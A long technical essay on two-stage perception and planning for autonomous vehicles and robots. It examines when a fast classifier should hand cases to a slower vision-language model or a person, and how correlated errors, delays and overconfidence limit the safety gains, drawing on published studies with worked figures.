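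General models also tend to be worse than specialists at naming closely related classes, such as species, according to *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026). Part of the reported gap in ordinary image classification comes from mislabelled test data. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues relabelled 625 ImageNet classes and found that the corrections raised the general models' scores by up to 10.8%. The case for two stages therefore now depends more on speed and specialised skill than on how much one network can learn. Waymo reports that its vision-language models lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own.

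### Proposing, asking and revising

The slow stage keeps proposing classes, asking the yes-or-no questions described earlier and revising its list until one class stands out or time runs out. Salay and Czarnecki leave open how to combine the answers but suggest several methods, including logics whose rules allow exceptions, because few everyday classes can be defined without them. Bayes' rule is a simple way to see what the loop can achieve. Suppose each question gets the right answer 95% of the time, whatever the class. The first question is whether anybody is sitting on the bicycle, and the answer is no. The second is whether there is a person on foot, and the answer is yes.

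| Class | Fast classifier | After the first answer | After the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Pedestrian | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Car | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.007 |

Combining two imperfect answers has replaced a wrong label with a confident, correct one, but the calculation assumes that their errors are independent. If poor light spoils both answers, the second adds little and 0.99 is too high. Errors also accumulate over long chains of answers. If a conclusion depends on 20 answers that are each right 99% of the time, all 20 will be right only about 82% of the time.

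*FASIONAD++* (Qian, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler version for driving. When the fast planner's proposed path scores badly or the score is uncertain, a vision-language model answers a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about the scene. The fast planner then uses the answers to revise its path. With one planner, the system reduced the collision rate from 0.53% to 0.27% on recorded drives, where other road users cannot react to the car. The vision-language model also recommended a manoeuvre, so the result doesn't show how much the questions contributed.

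### What engineers can check

Engineers can check different things about each kind of slow stage.

| Slow stage | What engineers can check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic rules | Every rule, and conflicts between rules | Whether the answers fed into the rules are true |
| Reasoning model | Whether its written reasoning fits its final choice | Whether the reasoning describes the scene correctly |
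| Person | Error rate on test cases, and reasons given on request | Knowledge and attention on a particular case |

*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated car ranked rules about right of way. By default, the car has the right of way at an intersection. A higher-ranked rule removes it when the light is red, and a still higher one removes it when an emergency vehicle is within 10 seconds or 20 metres of the intersection. The highest rule restores it once the car is on the intersection. An inspector can see that a car halfway across keeps its priority over an ambulance, and can question whether it should. But the rule about ambulances works only if the system recognises them, and in these tests the simulator supplied that information.

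Engineers can make a reasoning model easier to check by giving its reasoning a fixed form. In *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to list the conditions, the critical objects, the available lanes and its intended action before choosing a manoeuvre. A program then looks for contradictions, such as accelerating towards an obstacle the model has listed. On complex scenes, 97.20% of the outputs passed this check. The complete system chose the right manoeuvre in only 80.14% of all test scenes, however, because a plan can be consistent with a mistaken description of the scene.

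A person's knowledge can't be inspected this way, so testing matters more. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) recommend choosing human experts by how well they answer the kind of question that is difficult for the model.

### Testing the no-worse requirement

Salay and Czarnecki require the slow answer to be no worse than the fast one on every input, so whenever the fast answer is right, the slow one must be right too. When the fast answer is wrong, the slow stage may correct it or fail as well.

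Average accuracy can't show whether a system meets this requirement. Engineers have to run both stages on the same inputs and count four outcomes. Suppose they do this for 1,000 hand-overs:

| | Slow answer right | Slow answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fast answer right | 570 | 30 |
| Fast answer wrong | 330 | 70 |

The slow stage is right 90% of the time and the fast classifier 60%, so handing over is worthwhile. But the requirement is still not met, because the slow stage replaced 30 of the fast classifier's right answers with wrong ones. By the rule of three, showing that this happens in at most 1 in 1,000 hand-overs would take about 3,000 hand-overs with no such case.

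Few slow stages are likely to pass this test. In the wrist radiology report described earlier, for example, a large model failed it by overturning a correct label. A weaker but more realistic requirement is that the slow stage should prevent more harm than it causes. Engineers would then weight each reversal by the harm it could cause, since changing "pedestrian" to "cyclist" is usually worse than the opposite mistake. They could also require stronger evidence before the slow stage may cancel a cautious action.

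### A rule-based planner in simulation

Janssen and colleagues tested a slow stage that plans using ranked rules. A neural network, TransFuser++, proposes a path from camera and lidar data. A supervising program adds up the risks along the path, using the rules to decide, for example, how dangerous it is to enter an intersection. If the highest risk exceeds a threshold, a second planner takes over and calculates a low-risk path with a model of how the car moves. The trigger depends on the plan's danger, not the network's confidence, so it can catch a wrong plan even when the network assigns it high confidence.

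The researchers simulated 160 encounters in which another vehicle ran a red light. They varied that vehicle's speed and type, the intersection, and the distance at which the encounter began.

| Collisions with | TransFuser++ alone | TransFuser++ with the second planner | Newer network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other vehicle | 48 | 5 | 8 |
| Roadside objects | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 48 | 12 | 8 |

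Janssen and colleagues emphasise that collisions with the other vehicle fell by 89%. Including collisions with roadside trees and fences, the reduction was 75%. All seven roadside collisions happened at one intersection, where the second planner steered away from the other vehicle but planned a sharper turn than the car could make. Some of those runs might have ended in a crash even without the switch to the second planner. Only a paired count, like the one for the 1,000 hand-overs, would show how often the switch turned a safe run into a collision.

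The newer network, TransFuser v6, had fewer collisions in total without any slow stage, so the experiment is weak evidence that a system needs a second planner, although it shows that one can compensate for an older network. The conditions were also favourable, because the simulator supplied the map and the exact speeds of other vehicles, the program ran slower than real time, and the researchers set the threshold by trial for one kind of danger.

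### When reasoning makes the answer worse

Yang and colleagues compared always reasoning with reasoning only when a scene looks difficult. Their fast path chooses a manoeuvre directly, while the slow path first writes out the structured description. Before the model writes anything, a small network called the Arbiter estimates from the image features whether the scene is complex. Training adds an extra penalty when the Arbiter gives a complex scene a low score, especially if the fast path would choose the wrong manoeuvre.

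The test set had 574 scenes, 146 simple and 428 complex. An answer counted as right only if both the steering and speed decisions were right.

| Mode | Right manoeuvre | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 73.87% | 402 ms |
| Always reason | 77.87% | 520 ms |
| Reason when the Arbiter finds the scene complex | 80.14% | 430 ms |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the model reasons too much in simple scenes. On an open road, a full chain of reasoning may draw the model's attention to something at the edge of the picture and make it react to a hazard that isn't there. In their one example scene, the model makes an unnecessarily cautious manoeuvre in response to such a hazard.

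The gap between always reasoning and selective reasoning is about 13 scenes. Chance could plausibly explain a gap of that size unless the cases where one mode was right and the other wrong numbered about 40 or fewer. Training may also explain part of the gap. The model learned to reason on complex scenes and answer directly on simple ones, so it had not practised reasoning on simple scenes. A model also trained to reason about quiet roads might invent fewer hazards.

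The time saved is also uncertain. The Arbiter missed 6.65% of the complex scenes, so it must have sent about 400 of the 574 scenes to the slow path. At the speeds in the table, the average should be about 485 ms, not 430 ms. On six sets of unusual scenes, the Arbiter missed an average of 25.10% of the complex ones, and the system's accuracy fell to 65.47%. The model only chose a general manoeuvre for each scene, so none of these tests involved driving, even in simulation.

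*AdaThinkDrive* (2025) gives a second example from driving, in which a model that always reasoned treated a distant object in a simple scene as critical and planned a path off the drivable area. On a 100-point driving score, a model that reasoned selectively got 90.7 in simple scenes, against 88.5 for one that never reasoned. In difficult scenes it got 89.8, against 87.8 for one that always reasoned. Neither comparison measures the harm that reasoning does in simple scenes.

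Other studies suggest how such harm could arise. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports that, in tests that stopped models at different points in their reasoning, longer reasoning made perception worse, especially in tasks that depend heavily on visual detail. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) reports that reasoning shifts a model's attention towards irrelevant parts of the image, and that correct answers are associated with more attention to the relevant parts. This shift is a plausible mechanism, but a correlation between attention and accuracy does not prove that one causes the other.

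Reasoning helps with other visual tasks. On the visual puzzles of *VisRes Bench* (2025), it improved every model at every level of difficulty, and without it the open-source models did little better than guessing. It probably helps most when the hard part is relating things the model has already seen correctly. However, *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) found that one model could correctly answer 36.7% of a sample of 1,000 questions without its reasoning stage. On those questions, reasoning can add delay and new mistakes but can't improve the answer.

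### Sending the hardest problems to a person

In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, the last resort is a human expert. Zellinger and Thomson gave reasoning models 500 mathematics questions from the hardest level of a standard test. They treated long reasoning as a sign of doubt, because models tend to write more when a question is hard for them. The system sent the questions with the longest reasoning to the expert.

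Qwen3 235B-A22B, an open model from Alibaba, was wrong on 2.8% of the questions. After the system handed over 7.5% of them, the error rate on the rest was about 0.5%. DeepSeek R1's error rate fell from 5.8% to about 3%, but only after the system handed over up to 20% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 did not improve, because the length of its reasoning did not predict its errors well.

These percentages represent small numbers of questions. Qwen3 made about 14 errors, and roughly 12 of them were among the 38 questions handed over. That leaves about 2 errors in the other 462 answers. The exact binomial 95% upper limit on that error rate is about 1.4%, so the true rate may be above 1%.

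Zellinger and Thomson assumed an expert who answers instantly and is always right, rather than testing a real person. If the expert got 10% of the 38 questions wrong, the system would make about 6 errors in 500 instead of 2. If the expert failed on about a third of them, handing them over would bring no benefit. Zellinger and Thomson warn that the questions that are hard for the model may also be hard for people, which they call "accuracy drag".

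They also measured a "latency drag" when they put a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, in front of the reasoning model, Qwen3. Llama could answer a question, pass it to Qwen3, or send it directly to the expert. Half of the questions bypassed Qwen3, which by a simple calculation should have saved about 40% of the time. The actual saving was 28%, because the easy questions no longer reached Qwen3 and the remaining ones took longer than average.

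### Errors that both stages share

Accuracy drag is one case of a wider problem, which is that two stages trained on similar images often make errors on the same ones. If a fast classifier and a slow stage are each wrong on 5% of images, they will both be wrong on 0.25% of images only if their errors are independent.

For error rates $p$ and $q$, and a correlation $\rho$ between the two stages' errors, the probability that both are wrong is

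$$P(\text{both wrong}) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}.$$

Suppose that each stage misclassifies 500 of 10,000 images and that the trigger sends the slow stage every image the fast stage gets wrong, which is better than any real trigger would do.

| Correlation of errors | Both stages wrong | Fast errors the slow stage corrects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 475 |
| 0.2 | 120 | 380 |
| 0.5 | about 260 | about 240 |
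| 0.77 | about 390 | about 110 |

When the two stages' errors have a correlation of 0.5, both stages are wrong on the same image more than ten times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The slow stage is still 95% accurate overall, but it is wrong on over half of the images that the fast classifier gets wrong.

The highest correlation in the table comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, averaging 0.77. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. These are correlations in how far each forecast was from the outcome, not in whether a label was right, so the last row is only an illustration.

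When two models both get a question wrong, they also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on the first set, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where it would give 13%. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying the slow stage from another supplier therefore doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of the fast stage's.

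Agreement between the stages is weak evidence for the same reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

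Failing on the same inputs and giving the same wrong answer are separate problems. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines them in one measure, which takes all pairings in which at least one model is wrong and finds the share in which both give the same wrong answer. A similar measure on road images would suit a two-stage classifier well. The measurements here all come from language models answering text questions, so they show that the problem is real but don't give a correlation to use for a car.

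Some design choices make shared errors more likely. In Salay and Czarnecki's architecture, the slow stage queries the same standardised picture that the fast classifier used. If the standardising network blurs a person into the background, both stages miss that person. Salay and Czarnecki also suggest using the slow stage to label images for training and testing the fast classifier. Kim and colleagues show the danger of this in tests where one language model marks another's answers. The marker tends to overrate models less accurate than itself because it accepts wrong answers that match its own. Waymo builds its driving model and the Critic, the model that evaluates its driving, on the same foundation model, so the two could share blind spots. Waymo also reports using human judgement in its evaluations.

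A different source of evidence should help more than further reasoning about the same picture. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of exhaust fumes on a cold day, which can appear as a solid object in lidar data. A camera image can easily show that they are not solid.

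## Staying safe while the slow stage works

Handing a case to the slow stage helps only if a safe action is still possible when the answer arrives. In the best-known work on this problem, the researchers assumed a delay of 1.5 seconds for their slow stage in simulation and measured 18.9 seconds when GPT-4 reasoned step by step. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 21 metres in 1.5 seconds and about 262 metres in 18.9 seconds.

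Suppose a car keeps its speed $v$ during a delay of $K$ seconds and then brakes at a rate $b$. It can stop in time if

$$vK + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le D,$$

where $D$ is the distance to the obstacle. At 50 km/h, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 12 metres to stop. Waiting 1.5 seconds first raises this to 33 metres, and waiting 18.9 seconds raises it to about 275. But if the car brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, as soon as the doubt arises, it stops within 48 metres however late the answer is.

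*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by vision-language models, describes the same trade-off. The time a robot spends diagnosing a failure may cause the collision that the diagnosis is meant to prevent.

### Keeping the escape routes open

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, build the delay into the planning. Their system, AESOP, combines a fast detector of unusual scenes, a slow language model and a planner. In their main example, a drone is delivering a package and has several places where it could land in an emergency. AESOP works as follows:

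1. Before the flight, a small language model turns descriptions of normal scenes into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so similar texts get similar lists.
2. During the flight, the detector compares the embedding of the current scene with the stored ones. The less the scene resembles anything stored, the higher its anomaly score.
3. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the system queries the slow model.
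4. The planner has already computed a route to each available emergency landing place. These routes are identical for the first $K$ time steps, where $K$ is the longest time the slow model may take. After the alarm, the drone follows this shared section.
5. Within those $K$ steps, the slow model either chooses a landing place or decides that the scene is harmless and the drone can carry on.

The simplest version of the score uses only the most similar stored scene. If $e_t$ is the current embedding and $e_i$ are the stored ones, the score is

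$$s(e_t) = -\max_i \frac{e_i \cdot e_t}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert e_t \rVert}.$$

The fraction is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a familiar scene scores close to −1. In most of their tests, Sinha and colleagues used the five most similar scenes and set the threshold at the 95% quantile of normal scenes' scores, so about one normal scene in 20 raises a false alarm. These false alarms are tolerable in AESOP because the slow model can dismiss them, but each one slows the drone for a while.

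The planner uses model predictive control, which means it plans a few seconds ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. Before an alarm, it requires the normal route to share its first step with every emergency route. This prevents the drone from making a move that would cut off all its escapes. After an alarm, the drone generally slows down without being programmed to, because flying slowly is usually the only way to keep several landing places within reach.

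### What the theorem guarantees

Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone always stays within its physical limits and always has at least one emergency route. If the slow model chooses a landing place, the drone gets there within the planning horizon, counted from the alarm. The proof needs these assumptions:

- The planner can find a valid set of routes at the start.
- The drone can remain in each recovery region indefinitely once it has arrived, as it can after landing.
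- The slow model never takes longer than $K$.
- The planner's model of how the drone moves is correct.

The last assumption failed slightly in a test with a real drone. As the drone tried to land, the cushion of air that forms under it near the ground pushed it upwards, and the planner's model did not include this effect.

The theorem gives no protection if the fast detector misses the anomaly, because the drone then never starts to wait. It also doesn't guarantee that the slow model chooses well. If the slow model selects a burning roof and the drone reaches it on time, the guarantee is still met.

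### The results and the delays behind them

Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment. AESOP reached the slow model's chosen landing place every time. A planner that looked for an escape route only after the slow model had answered succeeded in 15% of flights. A second planner kept escape routes available but flew on as normal while the slow model was working, and it succeeded in 23%. In one of the second planner's flights, the drone could have reached either of two grassy fields when the system queried the slow model. By the time the slow model had chosen a field, the drone had flown too far to reach either, and it crash-landed.

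The 100% result follows from the design because the simulation met the theorem's assumptions. The comparison is more informative because it shows that escape routes help little unless the planner also allows for the delay.

The simulation gave the slow model 1.5 seconds. The hardware timings were much longer, as the table shows. The accuracy figures come from a separate test, in which the models judged written descriptions of unusual scenes for an air taxi.

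| Slow model | Dangerous scenes caught | Harmless scenes flagged | Accuracy | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 18.9 s |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.79 | not given |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning step by step | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 3.1 s |

The model with 0.90 accuracy was therefore more than twelve times too slow for the simulated planner, which looked only 4 seconds ahead. The real drone used GPT-3.5, a 10-second planning horizon and a speed limit of 1 metre per second. It handled the few test scenes correctly, including a blocked landing box and a harmless keyboard on the ground. But no experiment combined the 100% recovery rate, the 0.90 accuracy and a real delay.

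The fast stage has a similar mismatch. The smaller of two embedding models, MPNet, needs 0.028 seconds per scene. In a driving simulator, it caught 69% of anomalies such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The larger model, Mistral, caught 95% but took 0.32 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 4 metres. Both models were given correct descriptions of the objects in view. When Mistral used the object detector's descriptions instead, its average accuracy was only about 0.70.

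If one system achieved both Mistral's 95% and GPT-4's 89%, it would respond properly to about 85% of dangerous anomalies. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different tests, but it is a better guide to safety than the 100% figure.

#### When the answer is late

For the real drone, Sinha and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 the same kind of query 500 times and set $K$ to 4.3 seconds, which covered 95% of the response times. One answer in 20 would be late, so 4.3 seconds is not the upper bound that the theorem requires. No answer was late during the flights, but there were few flights. Setting a stricter limit requires far more data. By the rule of three, even 500 new queries without a late answer would show only that at most 0.6% are late.

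A cloud service may have no upper bound on its response time, since the connection can fail. Sinha and colleagues leave the choice of a fallback after a timeout to future work. One simple remedy is to choose a default recovery region in advance. All the emergency routes are still open at the end of the shared section, so the planner can take the default route if the slow model has not returned a result by then. The drone then still reaches a recovery region, although that region may be a poor choice.

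### Doing the slow work in advance

The same research group later developed FORTRESS, which does most of its reasoning before the alarm. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system queries its slow models during normal flight and stores the answers. One model takes 5.8 seconds to mark possible landing points in the camera image. Another takes between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on which model is used, to list general dangers such as being near people or high temperatures.

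After an alarm, the drone only has to check whether the description of a place is too similar to a listed danger, which takes 0.011 seconds, and plan a route that avoids such places, which takes 1.28 seconds on average. In simulation, these plans were safer and succeeded more often than those of a planner based on AESOP, which did not avoid such places on the way to its landing site.

The quick check can be more accurate than asking a reasoning model on the spot, but its accuracy depends heavily on the embedding model. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the best embedding model caught 82% of the dangerous descriptions and passed 98% of the safe ones. The reasoning model o4-mini caught all the dangerous ones but passed only 70% of the safe ones. The embedding model that did best on descriptions of boat scenes caught only 59% of the dangerous descriptions from the robot.

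Stored answers can also go out of date. A roof that was empty when the slow model marked it may have people on it a minute later. The quick check can catch this if the drone's sensors detect the people. However, the method assumes fixed landing points and danger zones, so merging into a lane of moving traffic would need a more flexible method. Even 1.28 seconds of planning is long for a car, which covers 18 metres in that time at 50 km/h.

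### Delays in newer systems

Slow stages still differ widely in speed. *AutoMoT* (2026) compares its own driving system with others built on vision-language models. Its system separates reasoning from control, so the slow part updates its view of the scene less often and the fast part uses the latest finished version. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) proposes a similar division. *SWIFT* (2026) runs the two parts on separate processors, and its fast part uses analysis from the slow part that is 1.0 to 1.5 seconds old.

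| Driving system | Delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, slow mode | 10.5 s | 146 m |
| OpenEMMA | 7.7 s | 107 m |
| AutoVLA, fast mode | 1.07 s | 15 m |
| SWIFT, waiting for the slow part | 0.93 s | 13 m |
| SWIFT, not waiting | 0.20 s | 2.8 m |
| AutoMoT, waiting for the slow part | 0.12 s | 1.6 m |
| AutoMoT, not waiting | 0.04 s | 0.5 m |

The systems did not all run on the same hardware, so small differences in the table mean little. SWIFT scored 94.1 on a 100-point driving benchmark without waiting for new reasoning and 93.9 when it waited, which suggests slightly old reasoning is good enough for most driving.

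Even when the system does not wait for the slow part, that part's results still arrive late. If a child stepped into the road half a second ago and the slow analysis is 1.5 seconds old, the analysis does not include the child, and the fast part has to recognise the danger by itself. Such cases may barely affect an average benchmark score. *RESETTLE* (2026), which studies robots that recover from their own mistakes, likewise warns that the observations and decisions of background monitors can become stale while the robot moves.

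Robots that handle objects often wait much longer. In *Thinking in Text and Images* (2026), a robot arm reasons for about 10 seconds before it moves, which the paper describes as a limitation around people. The system in *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026) takes about 30 seconds from instruction to action. Turning off the model's reasoning can cut each round of correction to a few seconds, but it makes the answers less stable.

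### Holding still can make things worse

Holding its position seems to be the obvious safe action for a robot arm while it waits. *Seeing What Still Holds* (Huang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulation where two robot arms lift a container, one loses its grip, and the other supports the tilted load until a recovery program takes over.

The researchers compared two ways of holding the arms during the wait. In the first, the arms are still driven toward the last position the controller commanded before the fault. In the second, they hold their actual position at the start of the wait. With a 0.05-second wait, one recovery program succeeded in 36 of 40 cases with the first method and 34 with the second. With a one-second wait, it succeeded in only 6 cases with the first method, but still in 34 with the second.

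The old target left the robot in a configuration from which the free arm had trouble reaching the handle. When the gripper closed, that arm was on average 127 millimetres from its intended position, compared with 14 millimetres under the second holding method. The holding method mattered much less for a different recovery program, which had 19 and 22 successes under the two methods after the one-second wait. So the first program looked far worse than this one under one method and clearly better under the other. Engineers comparing slow stages therefore have to test each one together with the action the system takes while it waits.

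### Red, yellow and green

Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HomeSafe-Bench*, propose a simpler rule for household robots. In their system, HD-Guard, a fast vision-language model labels each camera frame:

- Red means that an accident is imminent or already happening, and the robot stops at once.
- Yellow means possible danger. The system queries a larger model, which stops the robot if it confirms the danger.
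- Green means that the robot carries on without a second check.

The fast model keeps monitoring during a yellow alert and can still stop the robot by switching to red. But unlike AESOP's drone, the robot doesn't change its behaviour while it waits for the larger model. If the fast model does not recognise the danger, the robot continues towards it at normal speed until the larger model replies. In three published examples, the reply took between 3.1 and 7.1 seconds.

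In one case, the robot put a sealed plastic container into a microwave oven. The fast model gave a yellow alert after 1.0 second. The slow model correctly reported danger at 5.8 seconds, but the researchers judged harm highly probable after 3.9 seconds. Pu and colleagues argue that dangers which need this much reasoning often develop slowly, so a person could probably still have prevented the accident. This is plausible for a microwave, but less so for traffic.

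The yellow label also covers most housework, because it applies whenever the robot is within 50 centimetres of an object or is holding something. During a yellow alert, the camera supplies five frames a second. If the slow model handles one query at a time, it can examine at most about one frame in 16, even when no attacker is overloading it.

#### Measured accuracy and delay

Each of the benchmark's 438 video clips shows a robot doing something dangerous. Some clips come from a physics simulator and others from a video generator. HD-Guard raised an alert in 86.5% of the clips, but many alerts came at the wrong time.

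| Time of the alert | Share of clips |
|---|---|
| Before the dangerous movement began | 24.9% |
| In the best period for stopping the robot | 15.1% |
| Later, but before harm was nearly certain | 11.9% |
| When harm was nearly certain | 15.8% |
| Missed | 32.2% |

The missed share seems to include alerts that came after the accident, since it otherwise looks too high for a system that raised an alert in 86.5% of clips. In that case, about 13.5% of clips had no alert and about 19% had one that came too late. Only 27% had an alert after the dangerous movement began and before harm was nearly certain. The benchmark contains no harmless clips, so it doesn't measure how often HD-Guard would interrupt ordinary housework.

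HD-Guard scored 24.9 out of 100 on a measure that rewards timely alerts, while its fast model alone scored about 18. InternVL3.5-8B, a model similar in size to the fast one, scored 28.4 without any slow stage, although more than half of its alerts were premature. The slow stage added little to the average delay, which was 3.10 seconds for HD-Guard and 3.07 seconds for its fast model alone. But a three-second delay in the fast stage is already too long for many accidents.

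Another example shows why a delay bound has to cover the whole system. A robot watering a plant began to spill water near a radio. The fast model recognised the danger at 2.33 seconds, before the water hit the radio at 2.60 seconds. But other delays in the system added 1.56 seconds, so the robot did not stop until 3.89 seconds. The slow model finished at 8.11 seconds and wrongly classified the scene as safe.

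### A usable answer at any deadline

In all these systems, the slow stage gives no answer until it has finished. An ordinary neural network passes an image through many layers and classifies it only at the end. An early-exit network has small classifiers on some of the earlier layers as well, so it produces a rough answer first and then, usually, better ones.

Suppose such a network has exits after 5, 15 and 40 milliseconds. It can stop at the first exit whose confidence is high enough. If 70% of images leave at the first exit, 20% at the second and 10% at the third, the average time is 10.5 milliseconds. The network can also stop at a deadline. If the car must act within 20 milliseconds, the system uses the second exit's answer and its uncertainty to choose a cautious action.

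As in a detector cascade, the images still in the network at the deadline are harder than average. A second exit that is wrong on 3% of all images may be wrong on 15% of these, so engineers have to measure its errors on the images that the deadline cuts off. They also have to test the exits together, because each one adds a chance of accepting a wrong answer. A later exit, like a slow stage, can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

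Early exits mainly save time within one network. A later exit brings in no new evidence, because all the exits use the same image.

Language models need a different method, because a model that reasons step by step usually gives its verdict at the end. Sinha and colleagues suggest limiting the number of words or using the unfinished reasoning. A system could also ask for an immediate answer and replace it if the reasoned one arrives in time. But GPT-4's immediate answers missed 35% of the dangerous scenes in the air-taxi test, while its reasoned answers missed 11%. If only the immediate answer is available at the deadline, a verdict of "harmless" is therefore a weak reason to keep flying, although a verdict of "danger" is still a good reason to land.

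## Unfamiliar inputs that the fast classifier gets wrong with confidence

When the fast classifier is confidently wrong, nothing triggers the slow stage or the conservative default, so neither helps. Unfamiliar inputs can make such errors much more common.

Suppose that 1,000 of the million images in the earlier example show people on a new type of scooter missing from the training data. The classifier is confident about 900 of them, so those answers are accepted, but about 400 of them are wrong. The other accepted answers include about 95 errors, so the scooter images raise the number of accepted errors about fivefold, even though they make up only one in a thousand images.

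A calibration test on familiar images can't predict whether a classifier will be confidently wrong on unfamiliar ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 encoders, networks that turn a satellite or aerial picture into a list of numbers from which a simple classifier predicts the class. On two sets of clear colour pictures, encoders trained on satellite or aerial images had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.023, and those trained on ordinary photographs had 0.024. Under simulated cloud, the averages rose to 0.44 and 0.25, a large difference that couldn't be seen in the results on clear pictures. Under the heaviest cloud, confidence stayed so high that the system accepted nearly every answer, although only 15% were right on average.

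### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a mathematical reason to expect such errors in networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at a kink. A network of such units computes a function made of straight pieces.

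Take a network that reads a single number $x$ and chooses between two classes. Its training data lie between 0 and 10, and its last kink is at 10. Beyond that point the gap between the two logits follows a straight line, for example

$$d(x) = 2 + 0.5\,(x - 10).$$

The confidence rises from 0.88 at $x = 10$ to 0.999 at $x = 20$ and 0.999994 at $x = 30$ only because the line continues. The network was trained on no examples in this range.

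Hein and colleagues prove the same for inputs of any dimension. If $f_k$ is the logit of class $k$, then for almost every input $x$

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \; \max_k \frac{\exp(f_k(\alpha x))}{\sum_j \exp(f_j(\alpha x))} = 1,$$

where $\alpha$ multiplies every number in the input. The straight pieces divide the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions. A ray from the origin cannot leave a convex region and enter it again, so it eventually reaches a region that it never leaves. There every logit changes at a constant rate, and the one that grows fastest pulls away from the rest. The theorem needs the classes to have different slopes in each region, and Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition.

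Temperature scaling only moves the overconfidence to more distant inputs. With $T = 2$, the network in the example reaches a confidence of 0.999 at $x = 34$ instead of $x = 20$. A reject option based on the same confidence has the same problem, because it accepts any input classified with high confidence. The theorem does not apply to some other classifiers. For example, a radial basis function network gives all classes nearly equal probability far from the training examples, because its outputs fade with distance from them.

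The theorem doesn't strictly apply to photographs, because a pixel has a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested networks on real images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, they chose a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of pictures of those classes. The same threshold accepted 78% of pictures of house numbers.

Their remedy adds noise images to the training data and penalises confident answers on them. It also searches near each noise image for the most confident answer it can find and penalises that. This reduced the share of house numbers accepted from 78% to 12% without making the classifier less accurate. On CIFAR-100, which shows other animals and objects, the share accepted fell only from 72% to 71%, so the method helped little with unfamiliar things that resemble the known classes, as the scooter riders do.

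### Degraded images in a two-stage system

Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested how image corruption affects hand-over. They paired a small network with a larger one, ResNet-18, which received every image on which the small network's confidence was below 0.7. The small network had extra training to make it less confident when wrong. They applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity.

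Mitra and colleagues scored hand-over quality on a scale where random hand-over gets 0 and perfect hand-over gets 1. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the score was 0.686 and the system was right 92.2% of the time. Under noise, the score fell to 0.35 and the system's accuracy was between 58% and 38%, depending on severity. At the mildest noise level, the larger network was still 84% accurate, compared with 67% for the small one. They conclude that bad hand-over decisions wasted this advantage.

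The size of the loss is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. Even random hand-over should give an accuracy between those of the two networks, but the whole system's best accuracy under noise, 58%, is below both.

On CIFAR-100 the system failed in another way. Under the heaviest noise, both networks were right less than 10% of the time, so even a perfect trigger could not have made the answers reliable. Only a conservative default helps then, and the system has to detect when to use it.

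In another test, the picture gradually got worse over sequences of 30 frames. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 92.2% to between 80% and 85%. The share of images handed over also fell, from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%, when it should have risen. The labels changed less often from frame to frame as they became less accurate, so a trigger based on label changes, which might have helped in the Tempe crash, would have missed the problem. Operators who track the hand-over rate might even mistake its decline for an improvement.

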